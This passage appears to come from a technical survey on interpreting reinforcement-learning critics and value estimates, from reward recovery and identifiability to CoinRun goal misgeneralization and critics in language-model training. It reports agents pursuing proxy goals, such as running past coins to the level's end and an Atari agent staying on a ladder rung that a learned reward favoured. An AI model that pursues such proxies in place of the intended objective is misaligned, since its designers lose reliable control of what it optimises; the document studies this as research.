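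The subtraction also recovers a small reward from the difference between two much larger values, so small errors in those values can greatly distort the result. Suppose the reward for picking up the lantern is 0.1, which makes its action value 7.39. If the estimate of that value is 2 per cent too high and the estimate of the next state's value is 2 per cent too low, the recovered reward is 0.39, about four times the true figure. If the errors go the other way, it is −0.19, and picking up the lantern appears to be penalized. The critics that Ilyas and colleagues tested were off by about 50 per cent on average.

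Errors that the two estimates share do less harm. If both are 2 per cent too high, the recovered reward is 0.102. The error in the recovered reward is the Bellman error with its sign reversed, which Q-learning is designed to reduce. In the corridor where a critic doubled every value, the subtraction would correctly give zero at every step except the last. So the recovered reward can be more accurate than the values in situations that training covered well. In other situations, including states the analyst has edited, nothing keeps the two estimates consistent.

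The method works less well for PPO agents, which have no action values. Subtracting the discounted next value from $V(s)$ gives only the reward averaged over the actions the policy takes in that state. Without further information, a reward for the lantern can't be separated from a reward for walking past.

### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study how much other evidence can reveal about a reward. They assume unlimited data and a known rule by which the agent or a human judge chooses, and work out which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged.

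| Data | Changes to the reward that remain invisible |
|---|---|
| Exact action values | How an action's expected reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Choices of a softmax agent with a known temperature | The same, and potential-based shaping |
| All the best actions in every state | Anything that leaves the same actions best |
| Exact returns of whole episodes | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for steps no episode can reach |
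| Noisy comparisons of parts of episodes | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of episodes | Rewards for impossible steps, the overall scale and, in some environments, more |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. A judge who always picks the higher return reveals only the order of the options, but one who makes more mistakes when the returns are close also reveals the size of the gap. If cake is worth 2 and bread 1, a softmax judge with a temperature of 1 picks cake 73 per cent of the time. If cake is worth 3, the figure rises to 88 per cent. An error-free judge picks cake every time in both cases. The researcher can infer the gap only by knowing the exact rule that produces the mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely follow such a rule.

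The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes, such as finding a good policy for the same environment. For most of these sources, all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same best behaviour, so an engineer can use any of them. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how much risk is worth taking to get a better one.

The ambiguity returns when the agent moves to a different environment. Suppose the lantern lights only half the time when the agent picks it up. A reward of 2 for a lit lantern and 0 for an unlit one gives the same action values as 0 for a lit one and 2 for an unlit one. In a new cellar where the lantern always lights, the agent gets 2 for picking it up under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's effects change, a reward that fits the old action values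 perfectly could have any expected value in the new environment. Their proof allows rewards to depend on the outcome of an action. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, exact action values determine them.

Combining different kinds of data helps when they leave different things ambiguous. Researchers can use action values to detect shaping, some of which doesn't show up in episode returns, and use the returns to work out how reward is divided among outcomes, which action values don't show. Watching the same agent in several environments can also narrow the possibilities if the researcher knows how the agent turns rewards into choices.

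### Goals and planning flaws

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that proviso. They ask how a machine could infer human preferences from behaviour, but their formal argument applies to any fixed policy. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ paired with a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the evidence if $p(R)$ equals the observed policy.

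Several pairs fit the cellar agent equally well:

- a competent planner, with a reward of 10 at the door;
- a planner that does as badly as it can, with a penalty of 10 at the door;
- a planner that looks only one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does in each state;
- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces this policy, with a reward of zero everywhere.

The last construction shows that any reward can fit the agent's policy, given a suitable planner. Further observation can't show which reward is the agent's, because every planner-reward pair on the list predicts the whole policy, including what the agent would do in untested situations.

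Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the agent's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for any fitting pair can be turned into a program for the policy with a little extra code that applies the planner to the reward. A little more code turns the policy into one of the strange pairs, such as one whose planner ignores the reward. The strange pairs are therefore always nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its exact opposite. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a language could be designed to give the sensible pair a one-character program.

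They also argue that the sensible description of a person is considerably longer than the strange ones, because it would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They call this part mostly qualitative and state it as a conjecture, and it is easier to dispute. If a policy really did come from planning towards a reward, its shortest program might contain that planner and that reward. The sensible pair would then be about as short as the strange ones, but similar length would still give no reason to choose it.

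Another objection is that the argument proves too much, since it would also count against physics. Physicists split the history of the world into laws and starting conditions, but one could instead write the whole history into a "law" that ignores the starting conditions, and nobody gives up on physics for that reason. However, any split that fits is enough to predict events or an agent's behaviour, while the analyst needs the right split because she wants to know the reward.

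Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, or assumptions about what counts as reasonable planning. We can't get these from observation alone. People routinely agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

Besides observing the agent's behaviour, the cellar analyst can read the training code, test the agent's skill and inspect the network. Knowing that training rewarded leaving makes the first pair on the list much more natural than the second. But to conclude that the agent plans towards the door, she has to assume that training produced an agent that plans towards its reward, which is part of what she wanted to find out.

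### Can values reveal the future an agent expects?

Even if the reward is known, an analyst may want to know which future the agent's value estimate depends on. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) calls this the agent's intended outcome and argues that an analyst cannot recover it from the values after training. The paper's theorem covers any environment with more than one best policy.

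The proof is an example without discounting in which the agent moves twice, going up or down each time. The first move earns nothing. The second earns 2 if it repeats the first and 1 otherwise. Both "up, up" and "down, down" earn 2, so the value of the starting state is 2 whichever of these paths the agent will follow, and the path can't be inferred from that value.

In this example, an analyst who has only the value of the starting state cannot recover the agent's plan. An analyst who has every action value and a model of the environment can recover much more. The action values show that the agent will go up again if it goes up first, and down again if it goes down first. She can therefore work out what follows either opening move, although Yau and colleagues say that such contrasts are impossible to recover. She cannot determine the first move from the values because its two options are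 tied. But the example breaks ties arbitrarily, so the agent has no settled plan that is missing from the values. If the agent has a fixed rule for ties, or a separate policy as in PPO, she can read the first move from that. Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training could generate such explanations, but the example does not support a claim that strong.

The case for their position is stronger when the agent's estimates are wrong. Suppose a blackjack player gets 1 for winning and −1 for either going bust or losing to the dealer. A value of −0.5 for taking another card fits a forecast of winning a quarter of the time and going bust otherwise. It fits equally well with a forecast of winning a quarter of the time, going bust a quarter of the time and losing to the dealer half the time. We can't tell from a correct model of the game which mistaken forecast produced the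 value.

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record the expected future during training. Alongside each action value, the agent learns a belief map, $H(s,a)$, which contains the expected discounted number of times it will later be in each state and take each action. The map uses the same update as Q-learning, with a count in place of the reward:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha_c\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\right]$$

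Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ adds one visit to the current state and action, and $a^*$ is the highest-valued action in the next state. In the two-path example, the map for going up first contains one visit to "up" at the start and one to "up" at the second junction. The map for going down first contains the corresponding visits on the other path. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the products gives 2 for both maps, so the two actions have the same value even though their maps differ. If both the map and the values start at zero, this sum equals the action value throughout training.

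In blackjack, the researchers used the maps to compare a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recordings. The second agent's map showed that it stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated how often it would go bust. In a taxi-driving task, the maps for the two highest-valued actions showed two equally good routes. For another decision, they showed that the second-ranked action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

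The guarantee holds for tables of values but not for deep networks, whose random initial weights break the agreement between map and values from the start. Yau and colleagues tested neural versions and found them informative, but warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent. The method is also best suited to small problems. For their pole-balancing task, they divided the possible situations into 162 cells.

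A belief map also doesn't identify a goal. When the cellar agent takes the lantern, the map gives a weight of 1 to that action, 0.9 and 0.81 to the next two steps, and 0.73 to leaving by the door. The lantern gets more weight than the door only because it comes first. Multiplying each weight by its reward corrects this, because the first three steps earn no reward and leaving by the door contributes 0.73 × 10, the full 7.3.

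### How values merge means with ends

Without that multiplication, we can't tell from a value whether something is a reward or a means to one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies the consequences of mistaking one for the other when learning reward functions from human choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, her AI assistant might infer that she likes the taste of vegetables, when she dislikes it and wants to be healthy.

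The main example has three states. An agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. There it can stay or move on to a goal with a large reward $M$, after which it returns to the common state.

Let $\epsilon$ be 0.01 and $M$ be 100. A full circuit takes about 102 steps and earns 99, so the best policy averages 0.97 per step. Staying in the intermediate state averages −1, which is the worst possible result. Yet the intermediate state has a high value, because the goal is one step away. Marklund and colleagues model the confusion as a reward that mixes in some of the value:

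$$\hat r(s) = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s)$$

With these numbers, staying in the intermediate state is the best policy under the mistaken reward if $\beta$ is just over 2 per cent. The agent can collect the small false reward there on every step, but it can collect the large true reward only about once every hundred steps.

Marklund and colleagues also show how a common method of learning rewards can cause this confusion in practice. The method uses people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, and assumes that they compare only the rewards within each stretch. If they also consider where each stretch leads, the method attributes the future reward to the state at the end. When each comparison is between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons together link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

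Marklund and colleagues (2025) point to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the learned reward also favoured being near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The 2025 analysis suggests that this is to be expected when the real goal is hard to revisit and a valuable but unrewarding state along the way is easy to stay in. Their proof of severe failure covers only a three-state example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work.

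The analyst would make the same mistake if she treated the cellar critic's values as a list of the agent's goals. A new agent rewarded with each state's value would do best to walk to the threshold, which has a value of 10, and stand there forever. Potential-based shaping can use the same values safely because it adds a state's value on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so standing still earns nothing extra.

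### Splitting a value by type of reward

If the task has several kinds of reward, an engineer can keep their contributions apart. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed this in 2019 under the name reward decomposition. According to Yau and colleagues, it explains a preference for one action over another by the kinds of reward that the agent expects to change. The agent learns a separate action value for each kind of reward $c$:

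$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a^*)\right], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

All the components have to be calculated using the action with the highest total value. If each were calculated using the action that maximised its own value instead, they would be based on incompatible futures and wouldn't add up to the value of any policy.

If the lantern paid 1 in addition to lighting the way, the cellar agent's action values would divide as follows:

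| | From the lantern | From the exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lantern | 1.0 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Walk past | 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Taking the lantern is better by 3.0, of which 1.0 is the reward for the lantern itself and 2.0 comes from reaching the exit sooner. In the original cellar, the first column would contain only zeros, so the analyst could see at once that the lantern's value came from the door.

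An engineer can also give shaping rewards a separate column. With exact values, that column contains $-\Phi(s)$ for every action in a state, so leaving it out restores the original values. Yau and colleagues note that decomposition by type of reward can be combined with belief maps, which would show what kind of reward the agent predicts and where it expects to earn that reward.

Reward decomposition separates means from ends only as far as the engineer's reward categories do. If one category covers both a bonus for touching the lantern and the reward for leaving, the decomposition won't show which of them accounts for a high value. The components are also learned estimates, subject to the same kinds of error as any critic's. And they divide predicted reward, which may not match what the agent does when circumstances change.

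## When the policy and the critic disagree

When an agent's circumstances change, the policy can steer the agent toward one thing while the critic predicts reward from another. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, the platform game in *Understanding RL Vision*. In ordinary levels, the coin is always at the end, so the critic's value estimate could depend on either the coin or the end of the level.

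### The coin and the permeable wall

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 generated levels with a coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal that was correlated with reward in training instead of the reward itself.

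They averaged the critic's value estimates over 950 images, grouped by how far the agent had got through the level and whether a coin was visible. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels the estimates were most sensitive to, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They concluded that the critic had learned a proxy too.

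In ordinary levels, "move right" and "go to the end wall" lead to the same place, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just left of the wall. They conclude that the policy's proxy goal was to move right and the critic's was to move to the wall, so the policy had learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They attribute the difference to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to learn some patterns more easily than others.

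The count is strong evidence that this agent rarely turns back. If it had turned back 3 per cent of the time, it would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of going through 114 times in a row. But all 114 episodes come from one trained agent, so they don't show how often another training run would give the same result.

### A forecast or a goal

It is less clear that the critic had a goal at all. It predicts future reward, and in training the spot beside the end wall was about a step away from a reward of 10. We would expect any critic trained only on levels with the coin at the end to give that spot a high value. The threshold of the cellar door has a high value for the same reason.

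Langosco and colleagues argue that a policy consistent with the critic would stay at the wall, or return to it after passing through. But expecting it to stay treats a value, which is a prediction of future reward, as if it were the reward itself. An agent that predicts a coin beside the wall has no reason to stand still, and moving right is how it used to get the coin.

The expectation that the agent would turn back is better founded. If the critic's value is 9 beside the wall and 6 just beyond it, then with the paper's discount factor of 0.999, stepping through has a one-step advantage of 0.999 × 6 − 9, or about −3, and turning back has one of 0.999 × 9 − 6, or about +3. The critic's values therefore favour turning back, but the agent never did. The two outputs disagree, but in a place where neither had any training, because reaching the coin ended the episode and so the agent had never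 been past the end of a level. A habit of pressing right would produce the same behaviour as a goal of moving right. The paper proposes a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed, but computes it only for a simple grid world.

The image test can also be interpreted in more than one way. Because the agent usually runs past coins, an accurate critic would raise its estimate for a mid-level coin only to reflect the chance that the agent bumps into it. The high value at an end wall with no coin is a clearer error, because the agent will get no reward there. Averages can also hide reactions that cancel out. For example, buzzsaws raised the value in one position and lowered it in the next. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that, based on the pixel maps, the coin may still somewhat affect the critic's estimates.

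### Hilton's comments and later replications

A year earlier, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post from the same project, had concluded that the policy and the critic both favoured the end of the level over the coin. jbkjr and Langosco reused the feature-finding tools from *Understanding RL Vision*. On ordinary levels, one feature clearly detected coins. On levels with randomly placed coins, several features detected them, some of which also detected buzzsaws or coloured ground, and coins generally no longer raised the value. They called these results somewhat inconclusive. They got a clearer result by tracking the value through one episode, where it rose far more as the agent neared the far wall than it did for the coin.

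Jacob Hilton, the first author of *Understanding RL Vision*, replied that the agent was undoubtedly best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He had four comments on the feature analysis:

- The model had learned on the original version of CoinRun, but the modified levels came from a later version without the grey squares in the top-left corner. The test images were therefore less familiar to the network than the researchers may have realised.
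- They had used the modified levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure how much each one affected the value. A coin feature with a weakened effect might have dropped out of the selection. Hilton suggested choosing features on the ordinary levels and measuring them on the modified ones.
- If a coin feature had lost influence, either the earlier layers were detecting coins less well in unusual places or the later layers were giving the detection less weight. He guessed that both were happening.
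- The sample images for a feature are the ones that trigger it most strongly, so most of them may contain coins even if the feature gives coins little weight.

Most of this doesn't affect the 2022 tests, which used the later version of the game throughout and read the critic's output directly. It is still unclear whether the networks detect the coin. If a network fails to recognise a coin in the middle of a level, its behaviour doesn't show that it ranks the coin below the wall.

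*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a forum post about a related agent, describes a detector that became unreliable in this way. The agent had learned to find cheese in the top-right region of mazes. One channel of its policy network was usually more active when the agent needed to go up to reach the cheese. In familiar mazes, a total activation above 30 meant that the cheese was almost certainly further up, but this rule failed in mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

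*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper by Shah and colleagues, also found that the agent typically ignores a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level. Spreading the training coins over the last 20 per cent of the level was enough to make it go for coins anywhere. In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, placing coins randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the result. Even without such training, the agent may not ignore coins completely. In *CoinRun* (2023), a retrained agent did 3.63 per cent better than a baseline, but the paper suggests it may only have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

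No replication of the image test or the wall test seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), defines an agent's preferences by its behaviour alone. Brown and Young trained 108 PPO agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Most of the agents trained in two stages, with a different target in each. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze, ran 100 episodes for every pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

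These choices were orderly, though nothing in training required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, and in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second. This is good evidence that a ranking can summarise an agent's choices in unfamiliar situations. It doesn't establish whether the agents' critics would rank the objects in the same order, and the CoinRun results are a reason to check.

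### Different parts of the same image

The two outputs can depend on different things even in familiar situations. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, showed this for agents that computed both outputs with one network. They blurred a small patch of the screen, ran the network again and measured how far each output moved:

$$S_{\pi} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(I) - z(I') \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert V(I) - V(I') \rvert^2$$

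Here $I$ is the original screen, $I'$ the blurred one, and $z$ the list of action scores. Repeating this for patches all over the screen gives one map for the policy and another for the critic.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. As training went on, the policy's map came to centre on the ball and the paddle. The critic's map highlighted the upper left of the wall, where the agent was tunnelling through to score many points from behind. In Space Invaders, the policy's map highlighted the next target while the critic's still highlighted an alien the agent had just destroyed. The critic's map moved to the new target around the time the agent shot at it.

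This division makes sense because the ball's position determines which way to move the paddle, while the state of the wall determines how many points are likely to follow. Different maps are therefore not evidence that the two outputs conflict. Greydanus and colleagues describe the most important regions for the two outputs as generally very different, but they judged this by eye and didn't measure the overlap. Their policy measure also uses raw action scores, so a region would count as important if blurring it raised every score equally, even though the agent's behaviour wouldn't change. *TDHook* (2025), which presents a software library for this kind of analysis, still separates the two outputs. For one board position, it maps what affects the score of the best legal move and, separately, what affects the estimated chance of winning.

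### What separate networks learn

Garcin and colleagues measured the difference between policy and critic features. They trained PPO agents on sixteen games, including CoinRun, in two versions. In one, the policy and the critic shared the network that turns images into features. In the other, each had its own. They then estimated how much the features revealed about other quantities, using mutual information. For features $Z$ and the identity $L$ of the level being played, this is

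$$I(Z;L) = H(Z) + H(L) - H(Z,L)$$

where $H$ is entropy. The result is the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the level. With 200 equally likely levels, features that identify the level exactly carry 7.6 bits of information about it, and features that narrow it down to 50 levels carry 2 bits. The table gives the change in each measure when the networks were separate, relative to the shared network.

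| What the features give information about | Policy's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| Which level the agent is playing | −20% | +35% |
| The return from this point to the end of the episode | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two successive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two steps came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

The first row matters because an agent that recognises its training levels can memorise what to do in each. Garcin and colleagues prove that the gap between the average return on training levels and on all levels is at most

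$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z;L)}$$

where $D$ is the range of possible values and $|L|$ the number of training levels. Because of the square root, a 20 per cent drop in level information lowers this limit by about 11 per cent.

The paper uses a hypothetical assembly line to show why the critic requires more information about the level than the policy does. The agent accepts or rejects parts one at a time, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The right action depends only on whether the current part is good. The critic has to predict the remaining reward, which also depends on how many parts are left, and that number differs between levels. Features that contain only the value of each state would be enough for a perfect critic but not for a good policy, because a good part and a defective part can have the same value. With only those features, the agent could do no better than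 reject every part.

The rise in value information in the policy's features is more surprising, since a separate policy network is never trained to predict returns. Both columns use the same shared network as their baseline, so they can be compared directly, and the policy's features end up with about 97 per cent as much value information as the critic's. The critic can affect a separate policy only through the advantage estimates. Training on these estimates could make the policy network extract more value information from each image, or it could lead the agent into situations where the images contain more of it.

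Garcin and colleagues calculated how much of the images' value information the policy's features kept. The share was 89.3 per cent when the policy and critic shared a network and 90.1 per cent when they had separate ones, which is not a significant change. The images contained more value information with separate networks, so the critic had changed what the agent went to see. The share of level information that the features kept fell from 65.2 per cent with a shared network to 52.3 per cent with separate ones.

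This pattern doesn't hold for every method. In phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO that regularly trains the policy's features to predict returns, the share of level information rose from 70.0 to 75.5 per cent when the networks were separate. Separate features also can't explain the permeable-wall result, because that agent's policy and critic shared their convolutional layers. Their disagreement arose in how the later layers used the same features.

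### Looking for a value inside the policy

If a policy's features contain so much value information, an analyst might hope to find the policy's own estimate of value in them. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for such an estimate in an exploratory project with PPO agents that played Pong against each other. They mainly studied an agent with separate policy and critic networks, and searched each network's activations for a direction that behaved like a value.

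Their main method used no labels. In a two-player game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a moment that is worth 0.3 to one side is worth −0.3 to the other. They trained a probe $f$ on pairs of views of the same moment, $s$ from one side and $s'$ from the other, to minimise

$$\left(f(s) + f(s')\right)^2 + \alpha\left[(1-|f(s)|)^2 + (1-|f(s')|)^2\right]$$

The first term requires the two outputs to be opposites. The second, with weight $\alpha$, prevents the probe from outputting zero everywhere.

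The method had some success in the late layers of the critic. In the policy network and the critic's early layers, it mostly found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. This is unsurprising, because the loss formula favors a clear-cut fact about the ball over an accurate estimate of an undecided game. A probe that outputs 1 when the ball is on the agent's own side and −1 when it is on the other has a loss of zero, while a probe that outputs the correct values of 0.3 and −0.3 has a loss of 0.98$\alpha$.

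Dumas and colleagues also trained probes using the critic's outputs as labels, and these did find the value in the policy network. But they did not quantify how well any of the probes worked. The critic was also poor, with nearly constant values until the ball had passed the agent, so there may have been little for the probes to find.

This doesn't conflict with the 37 per cent rise that Garcin and colleagues measured. Mutual information counts any information that could be used to work out the return, whatever its form. The ball's position and direction are highly informative about who will win the point, so a policy that represents only those can have high value information without containing a value estimate. The labelled probes' success also fits this account, because a probe can learn to calculate the value from the ball's position. If good labelled probes had failed, that would have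 conflicted with the measured rise.

The critic also contains information about actions. *TDHook* reports probes that predict the action of a PPO agent balancing a double pendulum. Probes on the policy network predicted the action better than probes on the value network, but both did so better than a probe trained on the raw observations. Neither result shows that a network uses the information a probe finds there. To test whether a policy uses a value estimate, an analyst would have to change the estimate inside the network and see whether the agent acts differently.

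### Which output to rely on

The policy is a better guide than the critic to what a trained PPO agent will do. As jbkjr and Langosco point out, such an agent doesn't use the value estimate to choose its actions. Engineers could delete the critic after training and the agent would behave the same way. Programs that search ahead, as many game-playing programs do, are an exception if they use value estimates to compare moves.

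The critic still helps explain how the policy came about, because its errors can affect which actions the policy learns to prefer. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) studies agents that train in several environments with one critic that can't tell them apart. The critic then learns roughly the average value across environments. Suppose the average return is 1.0 in an easy environment and 0.2 in a hard one, so the critic estimates 0.6 for both. An action that earns 0.4 in the hard environment does twice as well as the average there, but its advantage is −0.2, so it becomes less likely. Mediocre actions in the easy environment become more likely. In a small example with 2,000 training runs, telling the critic which environment it was in corrected the signs of the advantages.

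A critic can also agree with a bad policy. In *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026), an agent for simulated tumour treatment first copied a teacher that cured the tumour, then trained further with SAC, whose critic estimates action values. The resulting policy gave a constant low dose that controlled the tumour without curing it. Along the teacher's successful course of treatment, the critic rated this policy's dose above the teacher's in 96 per cent of states. The paper takes this as direct evidence that the critic ranked the actions wrongly, and as consistent with the critic having made the policy worse. But an action value assumes that the agent follows its own policy afterwards. One step of the teacher's treatment followed by a return to low doses might be worse than low doses throughout, so some of these rankings could be correct given how the agent would go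 on to act.

The policy and critic are more closely linked in SAC than in PPO, because SAC trains the policy directly towards actions the critic rates highly. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) quotes an earlier paper's remark that "an actor can only be as good as allowed by its critic". The two can still differ. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-step task in which the critic overrated actions missing from its data, while the policy still behaved correctly. The policy concentrated on a narrow range of actions, so training never sampled the overrated ones. When a larger entropy bonus spread the choices out, the errors began to matter. An analyst who ranked that agent's actions by critic value could have put first an action the agent had learned never to take.

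A Q-learning agent has no separate policy, so if it walked through the CoinRun wall and carried on, its estimate for moving right would have to be the highest there. Its estimates could still be inconsistent between states. Suppose the best action value beside the wall is 9, and just beyond the wall the agent's estimates are 6 for moving right and 5 for turning back. Turning back leads to a state worth 9, so its estimate should be about 9. The analyst would miss this error if she only ranked the actions within each state, but she could find it by comparing each action's value with the value of the state it leads to.

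## Value estimates and score shifts in language models

Engineers also train language models by reinforcement learning, and most of the quantities defined for the cellar agent have a counterpart there. The state is the text so far, meaning the user's prompt and whatever the model has written in reply. An action is the next token, and the action scores are the logits the model gives to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. Choosing a token simply adds it to the text, so the next state is never uncertain. For maths problems, the usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The value of a half-written solution is then the probability that the model will finish it correctly:

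$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\left(R = 1 \mid s_t\right)$$

PPO needs a critic to estimate this probability. According to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), the critic is typically a second language model. Engineers start with either a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning or a reward model, and replace the layer that scores the next token with a value head, which outputs a single number. They can also attach the value head to the policy itself, as in the CoinRun agent.

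Many language models have no critic, so there are no critic value estimates to read. GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek-R1, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

Analysts also use a different baseline for language models, mostly comparing a tuned model with its reference model, which is the same model before the training stage under study. The reference model can already write fluent text, so the comparison shows what that stage changed. A random network is still the right control for a probe or a similar tool.

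### Critics that follow the problem more than the solution

A language model's critic is easier to check than a game-playing agent's because any partial solution can serve as a starting point. The analyst feeds the partial solution back to the model, has it write many endings, and counts the correct ones.

In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 endings from each of about 5,000 intermediate states, taken from roughly 1,000 maths problems. They kept the policy fixed, trained a PPO critic on solutions the policy had written, and compared the critic's estimates with the sampled success rates. On unseen data, the critic's mean absolute error was 0.161. They also gave every state in a problem the same value, the average reward over 40 attempts at that problem. This method ignores everything the model has written so far, but its error was only 0.164. With another common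 setting of $\lambda$, the critic's error was 0.169, slightly worse than the average's.

The sampled success rates are noisy. If the true probability is 0.5, the success rate over 20 samples is off by about 0.09 on average, so even a perfect critic would have an error well above zero on this test. The noise also makes two methods look more alike than they are. But Chen and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates directly with the problem averages, without using the 20 samples, and the differences clustered around zero. They conclude that the critic's estimates collapse to the average.

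Matching the average is still an achievement if the problems were new to the critic, because computing the average takes 40 attempts at each problem. A critic that matches it can estimate how hard a problem is, but its estimate gives little indication of whether a particular solution is going well, which is consistent with the value flattening that Li and colleagues found.

A further test used a larger model and five kinds of problem. This time, the critic had already trained on the data. The table gives the mean absolute errors that Chen and colleagues report:

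| Estimate | Maths with many numbers | Other maths | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 40 attempts | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| One sampled ending | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Two sampled endings | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |

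Hista, the paper's own method, uses the model's internal activations to find similar points in other attempts at the same problem, then averages how those attempts turned out. It outperformed the critic on every kind of problem, but so did having the model finish the solution only twice. An analyst who wants to value a few half-written solutions can therefore sample completions instead of using the critic.

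Critics do even worse at comparing alternatives. In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO critics barely beat a random baseline at ranking possible next steps in a solution, partly because most steps make little or no difference to the chance of success, so the options are often about equally good. When they replaced the critic with sampled endings during training, the models matched the best results of PPO and the other methods up to three times faster.

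Critics have not clearly improved since then. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic's estimate moves in the right direction as a solution progresses. In one example, the model correctly wrote that sin²x is 0 when a is 0, then wrongly concluded that x = 0 was the only solution. The sampled success rate fell by 0.992 over that step, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. Over many solutions, the critic got the direction right 50.34 per cent of the time early in training and 45.91 per cent at the end, which is close to chance. Sampling noise can't fully explain this, because in a separate test with a fixed policy, accuracy was only 51.19 per cent even for changes that stood out from the noise.

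Wang and colleagues' remedy uses a property of probabilities. When the model adds a token $a_t$, the log-odds of success change by

$$\text{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) - \text{logit}\,V(s_t) = \log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

Suppose the chance of success is 0.5, and the next token is three times as likely in solutions that succeed as in solutions that fail. The token raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 3:1, so the chance becomes 0.75. Their critic outputs one such change per token and adds them up, whereas a standard critic makes a new estimate at every token.

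The new critic got the direction right 52.71 per cent of the time, or 53.94 per cent for the clearer changes. It still raised two models' average scores on reasoning tests by 7.0 and 8.4 points. As with the robot critics that Ilyas and colleagues tested, a critic can be useful for training but a poor guide to individual states. A jump in its estimate when the model writes a particular word is very weak evidence that the word helped.

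### The log-ratio as an implicit reward

A model without a critic still has probabilities, and under certain conditions an analyst can calculate rewards from them. When engineers tune a language model, they often penalise it for departing from the reference model. For a prompt $x$ and a complete answer $y$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

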